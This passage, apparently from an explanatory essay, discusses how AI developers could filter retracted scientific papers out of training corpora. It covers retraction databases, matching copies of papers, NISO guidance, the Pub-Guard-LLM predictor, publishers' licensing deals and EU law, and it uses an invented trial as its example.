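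Such a system would have to distinguish the claim from the evidence for it. If a sound new trial finds that sea buckthorn reduces attacks by 15%, an answer citing that trial will closely resemble the retracted finding. The software should leave the answer unchanged, or add only that an earlier trial reporting a larger effect was fabricated. As with any filter, people who download the model and run it without this software, as Thelwall did, get only the labels the model learned in training.

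## Keeping retracted papers out of the next model

A developer decides which texts its next model trains on, though it can't control what software people run alongside a downloaded model. Leaving out retracted papers would remove very little training data. If all 68,000 entries in Retraction Watch's database were in Olmo 3's PDF collection, at that collection's average length of about 9,600 tokens, they would total about 650 million tokens, or 0.01% of the main training stage. Recognising the papers is harder, and no list of retractions can include papers that journals haven't retracted yet.

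### Getting a list of retractions

Crossref acquired the Retraction Watch database in September 2023 and made it free to download. Crossref's documentation, *Retraction Watch*, describes a spreadsheet that Retraction Watch updates every working day. Each row lists a paper's title, authors and journal, the dates of publication and retraction, the DOIs and PubMed IDs of the paper and the notice, and the reasons for the notice. Another column marks the row as a retraction, a correction, an expression of concern or a reinstatement. A filter that doesn't check this column would exclude papers with small corrections, and one that uses only the retraction rows could exclude papers that a journal has since reinstated.

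Publishers also report retractions directly to Crossref, and Crossref's *Ticket of the month* for December 2024 warns that some of these are missing from Retraction Watch's data. *Crossref acquires and opens Retraction Watch data* (2023), from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), gives 14,000 retractions in Crossref's own records, 43,000 in Retraction Watch's, and about 50,000 in the two combined. These rounded figures imply that only about 7,000 were in both, so about half of the retractions that publishers had reported were missing from Retraction Watch, and some 36,000 of Retraction Watch's were missing from Crossref.

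A developer therefore needs both lists. Since January 2025, Crossref's public query service has returned them together and labeled each record with its source. Crossref notes that the same retraction can appear twice, so the developer has to merge duplicates before counting retractions.

### Finding every copy

The quickest check is to compare DOIs, but placeholder values can cause false matches. When a paper has no DOI, the spreadsheet leaves the field blank or enters "unavailable", and a missing PubMed number can appear as 0. If the corpus also uses 0 for a missing PubMed number, matching on that field without excluding zeros would mark every such file as retracted.

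Most files from a web crawl have no DOI field. Software can look for a DOI on a paper's first page, where journals usually print it. It shouldn't search the whole text, because that would also flag every article that cites the Harlow trial.

As with a search index, the developer has to match copies that lack a DOI by title and authors. Titles change between versions, though. If the preprint was called "A herbal extract for migraine prevention" and the journal article "Sea buckthorn extract for migraine", the developer can match them only by comparing their text.

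The developer probably already has software for comparing texts. Given one copy of the retracted paper, a deduplication program like Olmo 3's could find the mirrored PDFs and any lightly revised preprint. It would miss a heavily revised preprint or a translation.

Text matching also finds papers that should stay. If a journal retracted a paper for plagiarism, the closest match may be the paper it copied. If the authors published a corrected version, as with the Mediterranean diet trial, that version could match the retracted one almost word for word. The developer can use the listed reason for retraction to send such cases to a person to check, and delete the rest automatically.

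### How publishers pass on a retraction

Keeping retracted papers out would be easier if every publisher marked them the same way. The National Information Standards Organization (NISO), a US body that writes standards for publishers and libraries, describes how to do this in *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024). It asks publishers to put "RETRACTED:" in front of the title, add a watermark to the PDF, and print the date of retraction on the first page and in a header. The colon lets software tell a retracted article from one about "Retracted Teeth". If an article isn't in English, the word should appear in both English and the article's language.

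A PDF marked in this way can be identified without a list. But the crawler may have downloaded the paper before the retraction, or found it on a site the publisher doesn't control. NISO recommends that publishers consider notifying preprint servers and repositories, and suggests that authors do the same for copies they have posted elsewhere. It also recommends, where appropriate and feasible, telling the people responsible for works that rely heavily on the retracted paper, such as a meta-analysis that includes its data, so that they can decide what to do.

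The document also describes faults in existing records that would cause errors in a filter. Some publishers have given the retraction notice the same DOI as the paper, so deleting everything under that DOI would also remove the notice, which is worth keeping in a training corpus. Other publishers have deleted a paper's record when they should have updated it. If a journal has closed and nobody is responsible for it, there may be no way to issue a notice. When a journal changes publishers, the new one may be unable to edit the old files.

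When one notice covers more than three papers, NISO recommends a title that gives only their number and the reason. Such a title might show that a journal had retracted 40 articles for manipulated peer review, but software would have to follow the links to identify them.

The stated reasons can also be incomplete. A publisher may need a university's consent to mention a finding of misconduct, and must otherwise leave the reason out. A developer who excluded only fabricated research would therefore keep some fabricated papers. NISO's recommendations are also voluntary.

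### Papers that no filter could have caught

Suppose a developer runs a perfect filter on 31 December 2024, just before training begins.

| Paper | Published | Retracted or withdrawn | Caught by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wakefield's vaccine paper | 1998 | 2010 | Yes |
| *Nature*'s adult stem cell paper | 2002 | 2024 | Yes, though not if the filter had run a year earlier |
| Harlow trial (invented) | 2022 | 2025 | No |
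| *Bixonimania* preprint | 2024 | 2026 | No |

It is possible to estimate how many papers are in the position of the Harlow trial. Imagine that journals retract 300 papers a year: 100 of them one year after publication, 100 after two years and 100 after three. On any given day, the papers that journals have published and will retract later number 100 + 200 + 300 = 600. In general, if the rate is steady,

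papers missed = retractions per year × average delay in years.

There were 6,844 retraction notices in 2025. At that rate, if retraction takes two years on average, about 13,700 papers would be awaiting retraction whenever the filter runs, though some of them won't be in the corpus. The database already has 68,000 entries, so a perfect filter would catch an estimated five in six of the papers it should. This estimate excludes flawed papers that no journal will ever retract.

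Paul and colleagues used 91 retracted papers for SciUnlearn. Journals retracted these papers after 2024, the year Dolma's developers published their description of the corpus, so checking the corpus in 2024 against a list of retractions would have caught none of them.

A developer could leave out recent papers. In the imaginary example, excluding everything less than three years old would avoid all 600 papers awaiting retraction. It would also exclude the latest research, which is a lot to lose to avoid a small number of bad papers. Some retractions also take far longer than three years. *Nature* retracted its stem cell paper after 22 years.

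### Predicting which papers journals will retract

Instead of waiting for retractions, a developer might try to predict them. The best argument for keeping retracted papers is that a system that detects bad science needs examples of it.

For *Pub-Guard-LLM*, Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) collected 12,192 biomedical articles from PubMed, each labelled as retracted or not. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 of these articles, about a quarter of them retracted, to predict the label and explain its answer. The model used only the title, the abstract and information about the authors, their institutions and the journal. The researchers intend the system to warn editors before peer review begins.

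They scored it by F1, which combines two measures:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

*P* is the share of flagged papers that journals had retracted, and *R* is the share of retracted papers that the system flagged. Averaged over five test sets, four of them on cancers absent from its training examples, Pub-Guard-LLM scored 76.2 out of 100. The best conventional classifier scored 66.9. A Llama model of the same size without this training scored 36.6, so training on the labelled examples clearly improved performance.

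The score would be much lower on an ordinary corpus, where far fewer papers are retracted. On the general test set, where 22.4% of the articles were retracted, F1 was 68.6. If precision and recall were both 68.6%, the system wrongly flagged about 9% of the sound articles. At those rates, in a corpus of 100,000 papers with Sokolov's figure of two retractions per thousand, the system would flag about 137 of the 200 retracted papers and roughly 9,000 sound ones. An editor who can recheck each flagged manuscript might accept that many false positives, but they make the system a poor basis for deleting papers automatically.

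The sound papers it flagged might also come disproportionately from less established scientists, because the model receives ratings of each author's citation record, the institution's average citations and the journal's rank. This information made the predictions more accurate but also introduced bias, and Chen and colleagues found that reducing the bias tended to make the predictions worse. The model's explanations also need caution, because it learned from examples written by a larger model. For a retracted article, the researchers told the larger model to make "a firm case" that the article should be retracted, so the resulting argument may have nothing to do with the journal's actual reason.

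Even so, Pub-Guard-LLM shows that retracted papers are useful for training. But it learned from a separate collection of labelled papers that its developers assembled for the purpose. A general model that trains on the Harlow trial among millions of other papers gets no such label, so it cannot learn from the trial what a fabricated one looks like. Developers can leave retracted papers out of the general corpus and still keep a labelled set for systems like Pub-Guard-LLM.

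### Whether open corpora leave them out

There is little public evidence that developers filter out retracted papers, even though the list of retractions is free and the text lost would be negligible. None of the filters that Ettinger and colleagues list for Olmo 3 checks for retractions. Because their account is so detailed, the omission is fairly strong evidence that nobody checked, though not proof.

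The corpora themselves are a better guide. Gracia estimates that peS2o contains 12,200 retracted papers, which shows that retracted work gets in on a large scale. To find out how many a filter could have stopped, someone would have to count only the papers that journals had retracted before the developers assembled the collection. That count would be close to zero if the developers had used a good filter.

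HighWire Press' *Responsible AI Isn't Optional*, a report of a talk by Pascal Hetzscholdt of Wiley, puts the number of retracted papers in the training data of major models at tens of thousands or more, without giving a source. Gracia's estimate makes the figure plausible, but companies that keep their training data secret have published nothing that would confirm it.

### What publishers have disclosed about their deals

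Critics of licensing worry that the archives publishers are selling to AI companies still contain retracted papers. Nguyen and Vuong made an early version of this argument in 2024. Taylor & Francis had agreed to give Microsoft access to nearly 3,000 journals for $10 million, and Wiley had earned $23 million from a similar deal with a company it didn't name. Wiley had retracted 8,000 papers from its Hindawi journals, and Taylor & Francis had retracted more than 350 papers in 2022 alone. Nguyen and Vuong concluded that AI companies were very likely to train on unreliable work.

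The terms disclosed so far for Wiley's deals don't fit the argument well. Its chief executive, Matthew Kissner, said its first two deals, for $23 million and $21 million, mostly covered titles published at least three years earlier. According to Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Wraps Up Divestiture Program, Looks at AI Opportunities* (2024), Kissner added that technology companies were mainly interested in books, not research. Josh Jarrett, who ran Wiley's AI licensing, told The Scholarly Kitchen (2024) much the same that October, but said demand for journals was emerging.

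Jarrett explained that limiting such deals to older material lets Wiley decide later how to license newer work. It also happens to give journals time to retract papers, as the three-year wait did in the example above. Hindawi's papers were a poor example because they were open access. A developer could download all 8,000 for free and train on them without a deal.

Wiley's AI licensing business has grown since then, so terms that applied to two deals in 2024 may not apply to later ones. Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Touts AI Strengths in First Quarter Report* (2025) reports $29 million from AI licensing in a single quarter, compared with $40 million in the whole previous financial year. By the end of its 2026 financial year, Wiley had earned more than $110 million from AI in total, according to Research Information's *Wiley research business grows as publisher hails 'breakout year'*.

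Taylor & Francis has disclosed less about what it handed over. The company described it to Omnibus, for *Academic publisher sells access to researchers' articles to Microsoft AI*, as "a range of archive content", which could mean most of the archive or a small part. A spokesperson quoted in Times Higher Education's *Academic backlash as publisher lets Microsoft train AI on papers* said that the agreement limited word-for-word copying and protected authors' royalties, and the company also stressed detailed citation. The publisher's web page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for academic research*, lists similar safeguards and adds protection against unauthorised access. Retractions aren't on the list, but the page doesn't present the list as complete.

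The evidence here doesn't show whether either publisher removed retracted papers before delivery. Ithaka S+R's *Generative AI Licensing Agreement Tracker*, a list of known deals kept by a research group that advises universities and libraries, found no standard set of terms. It lists how retractions would "propagate through an LLM" as an unsettled question. The claim that publishers deliver whole archives unfiltered is therefore unproven, though publishers could easily answer it by saying what they do.

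Publishers are well placed to filter because they know about their own retractions before any database does and can easily leave those papers out of a delivery. Hetzscholdt's talk presented licensing as a way for publishers to update content and correct errors. That works for tools that retrieve papers from the publisher when a user asks a question, as Wiley's AI Gateway allows. But if a model has already trained on the Harlow trial, a corrected file has no effect until the next training run.

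### Who could require removal

Paul and colleagues mention the "right to be forgotten" among the regulatory concerns that scientific knowledge in models can raise. This is the right to erasure in Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people ask an organisation to delete their personal data in certain circumstances, such as when it no longer needs the data or has used them unlawfully. Personal data means information about an identified or identifiable living person. The claim "Sea buckthorn reduces migraine attacks by 41%" isn't about any such person, so the law gives nobody a right to have it erased, even if it is false.

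Parts of a retracted paper can still be personal data. A case report might describe a patient in enough detail for neighbours to recognise them, and that patient could have a good claim to have it removed. The Harlow trial's lead author might ask to have their name removed, but the law makes exceptions for freedom of expression and scientific research, and these would probably weigh against someone trying to hide a fraud.

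The same law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. That right could matter to a scientist if a chatbot falsely says one of their papers was retracted, as happened in tests by Thelwall and by Metze and colleagues. A patient misled by a fabricated trial has no equivalent right, because the false statement isn't about the patient.

The EU's AI Act doesn't mention retracted papers. It requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and a developer can do both while training on the Harlow trial. But its rules for high-risk systems, which include some medical devices, require training data to be as free of errors as possible for the system's intended purpose. A regulator could argue that a device for recommending migraine treatments shouldn't be trained on a trial retracted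 for fabrication. The argument would be much harder to make about a general chatbot.

Among publishing standards, the NISO document comes closest to imposing a duty. It says that hosts of a journal's full text should send the retraction notice and the updated article to everyone who received the original, by the same route. An AI company that licensed the Harlow trial fits that description. But the document doesn't list AI developers among its interested parties or tell recipients to remove anything from a model.

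A licensing contract could require a developer to keep retracted papers out of its next model. The Bookseller's *Wiley confirms it is seeking further generative AI partnerships* reports Kissner's statement that Wiley's licences run for a limited time and allow only limited uses, so the publisher could add conditions at each renewal. It could send the developer a list of new retractions every month and require it to delete those papers from its search index within days and leave them out of its next training run. No publisher has disclosed such a clause. The clause would also have no effect on open-access papers, because their usual licences let anyone reuse the text and a publisher can't revoke them after a retraction, so filtering those papers is up to the developer.
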